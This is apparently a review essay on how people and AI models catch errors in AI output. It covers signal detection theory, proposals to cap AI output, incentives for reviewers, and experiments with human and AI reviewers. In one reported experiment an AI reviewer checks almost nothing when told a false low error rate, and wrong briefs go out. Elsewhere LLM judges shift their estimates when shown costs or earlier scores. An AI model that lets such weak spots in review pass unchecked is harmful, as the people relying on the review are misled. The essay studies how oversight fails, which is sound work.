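The paper argues that detecting errors is crucial and proposes signal detection theory, which it borrows from other fields, as a framework. It illustrates the framework with hypotheses about features of the task, the system and the person that may affect detection. None of these is a finding about how well people review AI output.

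The paper derives its most useful conclusion, which is that nobody can count hits and false alarms for unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose an AI system recommends interviews for 40% of male applicants and 25% of female ones. Flagging this gap is a hit if fairness means equal rates, but may be a false alarm if it means treating equally qualified people alike. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty for European law, along with the question of whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the AI developer's interpretation of fairness.

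Other researchers have since built on the proposal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two reasons for low sensitivity: the reviewer may not have the evidence of a problem, or may fail to notice it. Training won't help a reviewer spot a wrong account balance if the account record isn't on the screen. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, notes that researchers had speculated about sensitivity and response bias in judgements of discrimination, and takes a first step towards measuring them. That work is about discrimination between people, so applying it to AI review still means borrowing from another subject.

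Two of the three original authors also helped to run an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI system whose accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). In the last stage, when every recommendation was wrong, the participants still gave the AI's answer 42% of the time. Half of them had to follow a common piece of advice and make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, and in the last stage they did worse than the others (52% correct, compared with 65%). The published results cover accuracy, confidence and trust, so they test the advice but don't show whether sensitivity or the criterion was at fault.

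### Capping AI output at what people can read

Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, an unreviewed preprint, recommends a hard limit on the number of AI-assisted cases one person may approve in a day. He would also ban batch approval, rotate reviewers between types of task and cap the share of work that AI may do. He starts from three premises: people remain legally liable for what AI produces, they can read only so much, and competition keeps pushing output up. Since he considers the first two fixed, only the volume can change:

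V_eff = min(V, C_max)

Here V is the speed of AI output, C_max is the most that people can properly check, and V_eff is the speed the company should allow.

Naito's main argument is that expected loss grows without bound. He calculates it by multiplying the number of items by the loss from an error and by the chance that an error gets past both the AI system and the reviewer. If that chance has a floor above zero, the product grows forever as the number of items grows. But he doesn't establish a floor. He cites a proof that no language model can learn every computable function, which means that a model must make errors somewhere. Its error rate on contracts, for example, could still keep falling. If the rate halves each time the number of items doubles, the expected loss stays the same.

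Benefits grow with volume too, so even a loss that grows forever isn't a sufficient reason to stop. Naito imagines a drug regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, or one a year. AI then raises applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, so the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. Naito doesn't count the useful drugs, but if one application in ten leads to one, the regulator goes from approving 100 useful drugs for each harmful one to approving 1,000. More people might be harmed, but it's hard to call this a worse system without knowing how much good the useful drugs do.

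His better argument is that reviewers miss a larger share of errors as they get more to read. If so, there is a best volume, but it may differ from the number of items they can properly read. Suppose each item is worth $50 to a company whose team can properly read 100 a day. At that volume, 1% of items go out with an error, and the share rises in proportion to volume, so it's 2% at 200 items. If each of those errors costs $1,000, the company does best with 250 items a day. If each costs $5,000, the best number is 50. Naito's formula includes neither the value of an item nor the cost of an error, so it gives 100 in both cases.

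The formula also treats all items alike. The advisory firm can read 100 summaries a week, so a cap would cut its AI-written summaries from 500 to 100. But if each of the other 400 has only a 2% chance of error, leaving one unread loses six minutes on average. Writing it by hand might take an hour, and the adviser could make mistakes too.

Naito limits the cap to work where errors do great harm and nobody can formally verify the answer, such as difficult medical decisions, so he wouldn't apply it to ordinary document drafting. But stakes also vary within medicine, and a daily limit would count a routine repeat prescription and a cancer diagnosis as one case each.

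A cap makes most sense where a single error would be ruinous. If each item has a 0.01% chance of such an error, 1,000 items carry about a 10% chance of at least one, and 100,000 make one almost certain. Naito mentions companies that would accept a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in return for efficiency gains the rest of the time, and treats this as irrational. It is irrational if the incident could destroy the company, but otherwise the companies are weighing the risk against the gains, as an expected-loss calculation requires.

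Naito bases his claim that reading AI output dulls reviewers mostly on existing theories of how the brain predicts what it will see, and on existing research into attention and automation. He also cites measurements of language models, such as a 1.47% hallucination rate and a 3.45% omission rate in AI-written summaries of clinical notes. Those figures measure the AI system's mistakes, not any decline in its reviewers. Naito acknowledges that his argument is conditional and leaves the size of any decline to future research.

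### Matching the check to the creativity of the task

Sinha, Vracheva and Nistor (2024), in *Maximizing Generative AI Benefits with Task Creativity and Human Validation*, sort office tasks into four groups by how much creativity they require and how much human checking the AI's output needs. They advise managers to match the amount of checking to the creativity of the task. They expect large benefits from AI in three of the groups. The exception is routine work that needs a lot of checking, such as a compliance audit, where the checks could cancel most of the saving.

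This is a sensible idea, but creativity seems to be a proxy for how long work takes to produce compared with how long it takes to check. Sinha and colleagues expect AI to be worthwhile for creative work, even with extensive checking, because that work takes people so long to produce. Suppose an advertisement takes 100 hours to make by hand and 10 to check, and a compliance audit takes 10 hours to do and 8 to check. A manager can compare those hours without deciding how creative an audit is. She also needs to know the loss from an error, which isn't one of the framework's two dimensions. The framework gives summarising documents as an example of routine work that needs little checking, but a wrong balance in a client summary could do a lot of harm.

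The paper's evidence is a table of ten company examples, each rated good, mixed or bad. All five creative uses are rated good, including a Coca-Cola commercial and the design of new proteins. Of the five routine uses, one is rated good, one mixed and three bad, including Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The table doesn't record how much checking each company did, so it can't be used to test the advice about checking. The creativity ratings are also debatable, since writing messages to people who seek mental health support is rated low in creativity and diagnosing conflicts between employees is rated high.

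Some of the sources are also weak. The good routine example is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, according to Klarna's own press release. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their work is conceptual and can't validate the propositions, and that no standard measure of creativity exists across tasks. Most of the propositions are about what AI "can" achieve, so one success is enough to make each of them true.

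### Rewarding people who find errors

Fahn and Li want firms to promote people for catching subtle errors and challenging plausible but wrong conclusions. They reason that managers see finished documents but not the checking behind them, so employees who respond to incentives will produce more documents and check less. Where people can specify in advance what counts as correct, as in much software work, Fahn and Li would put more effort into specifications and tests.

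They support this with the Deloitte Australia refund. The 237-page Deloitte report included a misattributed legal quotation as well as the invented papers. The case shows that errors got through, but not that a different reward would have stopped them. They also point to evidence that people check less once an algorithm has checked first, but they name no study, so a manager can't look up how much less people check.

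Two of the same authors helped write *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), which presents a formal model of incentives. Based on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, the paper assumes that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only a little easier. As a result, firms have to pay more to make careful work worth the effort, and some will settle for adequate work. In the basic model, pay depends on whether the output is good, not on how many errors someone catches. The advice to reward error-finding fits the model, but the paper doesn't derive it.

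The same reasoning can support quite different advice. *The Incentive Reset* (Fahn and Gong, 2026) advises firms to lower pay for roles that need only adequate output. A manager therefore has to decide whether careful review is worth the effort before she can use the theory to choose what to reward.

Rewarding reviewers for the number of errors they find could also favour those who miss more. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 summaries. One gets risky summaries, 17 of them faulty, and catches nine. The other gets safe ones, two of them faulty, and catches both. The first would be rewarded more despite missing eight. In *The Verification Shift*, Fahn argues that firms must hold reviewers accountable for outcomes, which would at least count those eight against the first reviewer. A fairer test would give both reviewers the same summaries with known errors, and count false alarms as well as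 catches.

### Why these papers are useful, and how they mislead

Tracing the main claims gives the following result.

| Advice | Claim it depends on | Source of the claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study sensitivity and criterion separately (Langer and colleagues) | The same two properties describe people who oversee AI | Signal detection theory | Borrowed |
| Cap AI output (Naito) | Expected loss grows without bound | Assumptions about volume and error rates | Derived |
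| Rotate reviewers (Naito) | Repeated exposure to AI output dulls reviewers | Theories of perception and research on automation | Borrowed |
| Match checking to creativity (Sinha and colleagues) | Checks can cancel the saving on routine work | Reasoning from examples | Derived |
| Promote people who find errors (Fahn and Li) | People check less when only output is rewarded | Economic reasoning about incentives | Derived |

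These papers are useful even though the last column never reads "measured". A synthesis can connect researchers who don't usually read each other's work and help them decide what to count. Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to derive two rival predictions about how AI reviewers respond to a detailed account of someone's checks. The account might make errors harder to see, which would lower sensitivity, or it might make the reviewers more suspicious, which would shift the criterion. Recording only accuracy would not have distinguished these effects.

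A company with a few dozen reviewers could also test Naito's advice before reorganising everyone's work. If repeated exposure dulls reviewers, those who read the same kind of AI draft for weeks should catch fewer planted errors than those who rotate between tasks.

Readers may mistake a proposal or an illustration for a result. Langer and colleagues call signal detection theory a "promising framework". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling it "an effective method to model human oversight". Naito's figure of ten harmful drugs a year comes from invented numbers, but someone could easily present it as a forecast. He encourages this by adding that the scenario "is not hypothetical" because patent filings in Japan rose to about 82,000 in December 2025, 2.7 times the previous month's level. He gives no source for the filings figure, and a rise in filings isn't evidence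 that examiners missed more errors.

Findings from one kind of work can also be weaker evidence about another. A radar operator looks for a signal on a screen, and a factory inspector can compare a part with its specification, but someone reading a strategy paper often has no such standard. Naito makes much the same point when he contrasts a temperature gauge, which has a defined normal range, with prose, which reviewers judge against their own sense of what's normal. Yet he supports his claims about people who read prose with research on automated plants.

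Another problem is that formulas make a guess look like a measurement. To apply Naito's cap, a manager has to estimate C_max. One person can do 40 careful checks in an eight-hour day if each takes 12 minutes, but only 24 if each takes 20. Naito also argues that reviewers' real capacity falls below C_max as they get used to AI output, so by his reasoning the cap should be lower still, but nobody has measured by how much.

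A manager can put three questions to any paper of this kind:

1. **Whom did anyone observe, and what were they doing?** If the answer is pilots, or nobody, the advice is something to try on a small scale first.
2. **Does the advice change with my own benefits and losses?** Naito's cap doesn't, although the best volume in the example above went from 250 items to 50 when an error became more expensive.
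3. **What result in my own office would show that the advice is wrong?** For Fahn and Li's proposal, it would be a new reward after which reviewers flag more items but catch no more of the planted errors.

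## Experiments with human reviewers

In the models, reviewers catch a steady share of errors, check more carefully when an error is more likely or more serious, and improve the work. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions on people, though seldom in conditions much like those in an office.

### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the claim was correct. ("Scope" is the category of emissions, such as those from the company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language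 models had made on such tables.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight conditions, which varied whether the first three claims were all right or all wrong, whether participants had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a claim, and whether the most accurate 10% would get a bonus. They scored everyone on the other seven claims, four of which (57%) were wrong.

| Kind of error | Share caught |
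|---|---|
| Spelling mistake or wrong digit | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

To catch the last kind, participants had to understand the rules at the bottom of the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. They judged about two-thirds of the claims correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every claim without reading it.

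These results are evidence against using one detection rate for all errors. Suppose half of an AI system's errors are wrong digits and half are conceptual. At the rates above, reviewers would catch 57% of the errors. If a new version copies digits more reliably, so that 90% of the remaining errors are conceptual, the same reviewers would catch only 36%.

The 31% is less reliable than a sample of 2,784 people suggests, though. The seven scored claims included four errors, each of a different kind, so the figure probably comes from a single table, and other conceptual errors could be easier or harder to spot. Participants did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted a correct claim. To see why it was correct, they had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

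Experts also miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the AI's ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, their overall results imply a sensitivity of about 1.0, half that of the team in the signal detection example. The experts seldom revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, doing so for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct ratings.

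### Costs, stakes and readiness to flag errors

Half of Beck's participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a claim, which made reporting an error more work. They rejected fewer claims than the others, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68%, compared with 66%), but the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

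In signal detection terms, the extra typing mainly moved the criterion, which is the threshold for marking a claim as wrong. Beck and colleagues treat this as a problem and suggest having one group judge the claims and another correct them. That's good advice for the advisory firm, where a missed error is far worse than a false alarm. The typing did no harm if the two are equally bad.

The bonus had no clear effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people check more carefully when they have more to lose from mistakes, because the bonus was small. Participants were paid £1.95, and the top tenth received another 75 pence, an average of 7.5 pence per person. Even a larger bonus might not have helped participants who didn't understand the definitions.

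Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. That supports the direction of the search model's prediction, but a manager who wants to pay for careful review also needs to know how much extra checking the money would produce.

One experiment suggests that managers who monitor how their staff use AI could make them reject good AI work along with the bad. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants gave an answer and could then switch to an AI system's recommendation. Some knew that a member of the research team would review their use of the AI. This group followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group, which followed 44%, and got fewer answers right, even though everyone's pay depended only on performance. The experiment wasn't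 large, with 110 people in each condition.

Beck and colleagues also asked some participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. People with less favourable attitudes were more accurate, and the researchers call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. They had this information for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics might explain the difference.

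This evidence is also a poor reason to pick reviewers for their scepticism. The sceptics caught more errors but raised more false alarms, and being quick to reject claims is a good strategy when 57% of them are wrong. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 72% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of sound items, while an enthusiast catches 62% and wrongly flags 24%. The sceptic is more accurate at an error rate of 57% (71% to 68%), but the enthusiast is more accurate at 5% (75% to 70%). The sceptic could still be the better choice at 5% if missed errors do enough harm.

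A written account of how an AI system did its work might also change how suspicious reviewers are. The September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens with people, because all its overseers were AI models, and even their responses varied widely. As the accounts became more detailed, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two Anthropic models barely changed.

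### When the AI says how sure it is

According to the search model, reviewers who know each item's probability of error should spend most of their time where errors are likely. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how people respond to such probabilities. In July 2024, 1,501 people on Prolific each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. Each statement came with a calibrated probability that it was true, based on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

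When the AI was certain that a statement was true, participants spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The search model predicts a larger reduction. If a calibrated system is certain, there are no errors to find, so participants should spend only the time they need to read the statement and enter an answer.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time. They would have been right almost as often (73.3%) by always giving the answer the AI rated more likely. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, clearly better than a coin toss. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than the AI because they overruled it too often.

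The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1.

The drop in effort did much less damage. Seeing the AI's probability reduced the average time per statement by about four seconds, but the researchers found no measurable loss in the overall quality of people's own judgements. Those judgements did become 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false. The results offer some reassurance to managers who worry that confidence scores will make their staff lazy, at least for short tasks where people are paid for correct answers.

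The researchers then used these results to work out when the AI should decide alone. In September 2024 they tested several arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
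| The AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

The best arrangement sent people only the statements that the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%. This resembles the two-threshold policy for a cheap check, except that Agarwal and colleagues measured the reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming they were always right. The arrangement was more accurate than having people review everything and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference.

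When the AI was confident, people introduced more mistakes than they removed, so a review can make the work worse. However, the thresholds treat accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad. A newspaper that minded printing a false statement much more than dropping a true one would need different thresholds.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the arrangement would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web search, Sol judged 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Its benefit over using the AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

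Those figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's supposed mistakes and judged that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous entry in the database. If that share is typical, Sol's real error rate was closer to 5% than 14%, and some of the people marked wrong for disagreeing with the key were right.

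### When errors are rare

Most research on rare errors concerns images. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect, known as the low-prevalence effect, in airport security officers and in drivers watching for road hazards.

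Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. Harder cases can't explain the difference, since the images were the same, but people may also concentrate better in a special session.

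Some misses happen because people stop looking too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, people searching for rare targets tend to give up earlier and inspect less of the image. The search model predicts that a sensible reviewer would do the same.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tested for missed rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right helped them find more rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. If slowing people down works no better for documents, requiring at least 12 minutes of review per draft may not catch many more errors.

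Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. They analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of them on average. (A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who minded misses and false alarms equally would do best by missing 54%, so this needn't mean that the students were careless.)

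The researchers then combined the judgements of seven students by majority vote, and the vote missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did. When reviewers judge independently, a majority vote reduces misses only if each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If seven reviewers each miss 30% of errors, their majority misses 13%, but if each misses 51%, the majority misses about 52%. A manager whose reviewers miss most errors would do better to recheck any item that at least one of them flags, and accept the extra false alarms.

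Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people how they had done on those. When half of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, particularly after the researchers corrected for people's tendency to set the probabilities too low.

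A manager could copy both methods by mixing in old drafts with known errors and asking reviewers how likely each draft is to be wrong. Seeing more errors probably increases reviewers' willingness to flag them more than their ability to spot them, so this would probably lead to more false alarms. Client summaries may differ from medical images, because a reviewer who must check each balance against the account record can't give up early as easily.

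### The break-even defect cost

Experiments that compare work done with and without AI often find that the AI saves time but lets more errors escape. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an escaped error. The result, called the *break-even defect cost*, is the loss per escaped error at which the AI's benefit disappears. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and adds three escaped errors per 100 tasks, the break-even cost is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if the loss per escaped error is smaller than that.

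He applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

| Group | Correct | Minutes | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 | 47 minutes |

For the group with training, the calculation is

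(37.7 − 26.2) / (0.845 − 0.600) = 11.5 / 0.245 = 47 minutes

Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. Doing the task by hand took 38 minutes, so GPT-4 would have saved a little time if someone always noticed a wrong answer immediately and redid the work. If a wrong answer took 300 minutes to fix, as at the advisory firm, the consultants with training would have saved 11.5 minutes per task but lost an average of 73.5 minutes later.

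Compared with consultants who had only GPT-4, those who also had training saved another 4.7 minutes but gave wrong answers 10.6 percentage points more often. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have realised that a wrong answer in an experiment would matter little to them, and sensibly checked less. Lijo notes that the published data fit either explanation.

All of this applies to GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and to one task chosen because the model was expected to get it wrong. A current model might well get it right. If consultants with AI were as accurate as those without it, AI would save time without adding errors, and the break-even cost would no longer matter.

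The same division gives the review time per mistake prevented in the fact-checking experiment. In the best arrangement, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement and raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone, which is about 21 minutes of work per mistake prevented. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted figure is roughly 25 minutes, if people spend as long on each statement they see. People would prevent far fewer mistakes with the better model, but each one would take only slightly longer to prevent. If each mistake wastes 300 minutes, that review would still save much more time than it takes.

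### How far the results apply to office work

In the experiments on AI output, participants saw high error rates of 57% for the emissions claims, 27% for GPT-4o's answers and about 25% for the teaching ratings. Even when scored with the flawed answer key, GPT-5.6 Sol had half GPT-4o's error rate on the same kind of statements. Finding an error in every second item constantly reminds a reviewer to keep looking. If the low-prevalence effect applies to documents, a manager whose AI system errs 1% of the time should expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors than they did in these experiments.

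Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Lijo, citing Kumar and colleagues (2026), warns that they can make detection look better than it is. Results also depend on the size of the errors researchers choose to plant. The *EduPanel* experts caught nearly twice as many four-point errors as two-point errors. Beck and colleagues at least modelled their errors on mistakes that language models had made.

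The sessions were also short. Beck's participants spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, and Agarwal's first group typically took 44 minutes for the whole experiment. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions may have been too short for fatigue to show. Neither experiment measured how well people review after months of reading the same kind of draft.

Most of the participants were paid small amounts to work on subjects they had no particular reason to care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this affects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's advice. Five of the nine studies it lists as finding this bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing something close to their own jobs found much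 weaker bias or none.

Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers, however. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians and medical students often followed the AI's advice even though all of it was wrong, and the radiologists missed cancers when cancers were rare. Experts may also make different mistakes from amateurs. Agarwal and colleagues note that in earlier research, professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's advice but weren't overconfident in their own judgement, whereas the online fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence. Training that makes amateurs less overconfident might therefore not help radiologists.

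Researchers have a practical reason to use high error rates. To measure a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, they need reviewers to see around 100 faulty items. At 12 minutes per review, that takes 200 reviews (40 hours) if half the items are faulty, but 10,000 reviews (2,000 hours) if 1% are. The mammography study avoided most of the extra reviewing by hiding its test cases in work that radiologists had to do anyway. The advisory firm could do the same, but its staff read only 100 summaries a week. At one planted error a week, it would need about two years to reach 100.

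## Experiments with AI systems as reviewers

Firms increasingly let one AI model check another's work, as OpenAI does with code. AI reviewers are also much easier to study than people, because an experimenter can set the error rate exactly, record everything the reviewer looks at, and run hundreds of reviews for a few dollars. But the results are weak evidence about human reviewers, and they may not hold for the next model.

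### An AI reviewer that pays for each look-up

Lijo tested his search model on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 540 sessions. Claude reviewed drafts of a one-page brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The correct figures came from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer couldn't know them from memory. Each draft contained no error or one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped.

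To check a figure, the reviewer had to use a look-up tool that displayed one line of one company's accounts. The prompt set the time for each look-up at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 600. Checking the whole brief takes nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

Lijo also limited the number of look-ups on drafts that all contained an error, to measure how often shorter checks would catch it. The last three columns below show the average cost per draft at three error rates, based on his detection rates and including the cost of missed errors.

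| Look-ups | Errors caught | Minutes at 2% | Minutes at 5% | Minutes at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 32% | 11 | 23 | 44 |
| 3 | 48% | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 100% | 27 | 27 | 27 |

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the search model predicts. But it used either no look-ups or all nine in 96% of the 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. It checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all of them from 10% upwards. The reviewer mostly compared a full check with no check and overlooked the options in between. It lost little time as a result, since a single look-up would have saved less than a minute per draft at 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

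Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, but told it the rate was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews it looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate for the same drafts, none went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

At a 3% error rate, a full check isn't worth doing at the prices in the reviewer's prompt, so the reviewer wasn't careless to skip some lines. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all the harm came from lines it never looked up.

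A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. A manager who puts an error rate in a reviewer's prompt therefore needs to get it from an audit. If she doesn't have a reliable figure, requiring a full check is safer than supplying a guess with a warning.

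A thorough AI review can waste money when the drafts rarely contain errors. Lijo had the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 write 20 briefs and told the reviewer nothing about Haiku's record. The reviewer checked every line and correctly found no errors. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no errors in 140 briefs in the whole experiment, which puts the 95% upper limit on its error rate at 2.1%. At the prices given in the prompt, that is low enough to skip the full check.

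The experiment tested only one reviewer model, and its prompt spelled out the costs, so the results may show little more than that the model can follow instructions and do arithmetic. The errors were planted, and some kinds were much easier to catch than others. With one to nine look-ups, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds of error. Lijo fixed the design in his own code repository before the main run but didn't register it with an outside body. The 2% condition had no faulty drafts and the 5% condition had only one, so the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare.

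### Probabilities that change with the costs

Lijo told his reviewer the error rate, so it only had to decide how much to check. An AI reviewer often has to estimate the probability of an error itself, and telling it the costs can distort that estimate.

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers to judge 720 code changes, half of which had failed an automatic test. The reviewers had to state the probability of failure and then accept or reject the change. One version of the prompt treated accepting a bad change and rejecting a good one as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad change as ten times as bad, which lowers the probability of failure above which a reviewer should reject a change from 50% to 9.1% (1/11).

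The costs should affect only the threshold, because they don't change whether the code works. But the reviewers' stated probabilities differed between the two versions by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of this was inconsistency, since repeating an identical prompt also changed the answers by 5 to 15 points. After allowing for this, the costs added between 2 and 7 points, though for one reviewer, DeepSeek, the increase could have been chance.

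In a matched set of cases, three of the four reviewers gave lower probabilities of failure, on average, when failures were more expensive. A drop of a few percentage points can change a reviewer's decision when its estimate is near the threshold for rejection. For example, suppose a reviewer would give a code change a 14% chance of failure under equal costs. When failures cost ten times as much, the threshold is 9.1%, so the reviewer should reject the change. But if the higher cost lowers its estimate to 8%, it will accept the change.

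The table gives the loss for each pair of changes, one good and one bad, when accepting the bad one adds 10 to the loss and rejecting the good one adds 1.

| Method | DeepSeek | Grok | Mistral | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees the 10-to-1 costs and decides | 2.55 | 1.37 | 2.48 | 3.74 |
| The model sees the 10-to-1 costs, and software applies the threshold to its probability | 2.40 | 1.24 | 2.44 | 3.53 |
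| The model sees equal costs, and software applies the 10-to-1 threshold | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| The model sees no costs, and software calibrates its probability and applies the threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reject everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the threshold into software barely helped if the prompt had already given the model the 10-to-1 costs. Most of the improvement came from asking for the probability in a different prompt. A manager should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning costs, then apply the threshold in a spreadsheet or program. She can also compare the probabilities with audit results and, if the cost of an error changes, adjust the threshold without repeating the review.

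However, the last method rejected every change, which is why its loss matched that of rejecting everything. The probabilities weren't accurate enough to justify accepting any change, given the losses from wrong decisions. Asking for the probabilities separately prevented approvals that would have caused large losses, but in an office, someone would still have had to read all the work.

When the two mistakes were equally bad, the method made much less difference. The average loss was 0.83 when the models decided for themselves, and 0.80 when software combined the warnings they had seen from another AI checker with the probabilities they gave without being told how bad each mistake would be. The case for separating the steps is therefore strongest where one mistake is much worse than the other, as with the client summaries. Half of the code changes were bad by design, so these losses don't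 predict what would happen in ordinary work.

### Earlier scores that pull the verdict

A reviewer's prompt may also contain the verdict from an earlier check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects eight models that scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

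Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for code reviews than for summaries, factual answers or creative writing.

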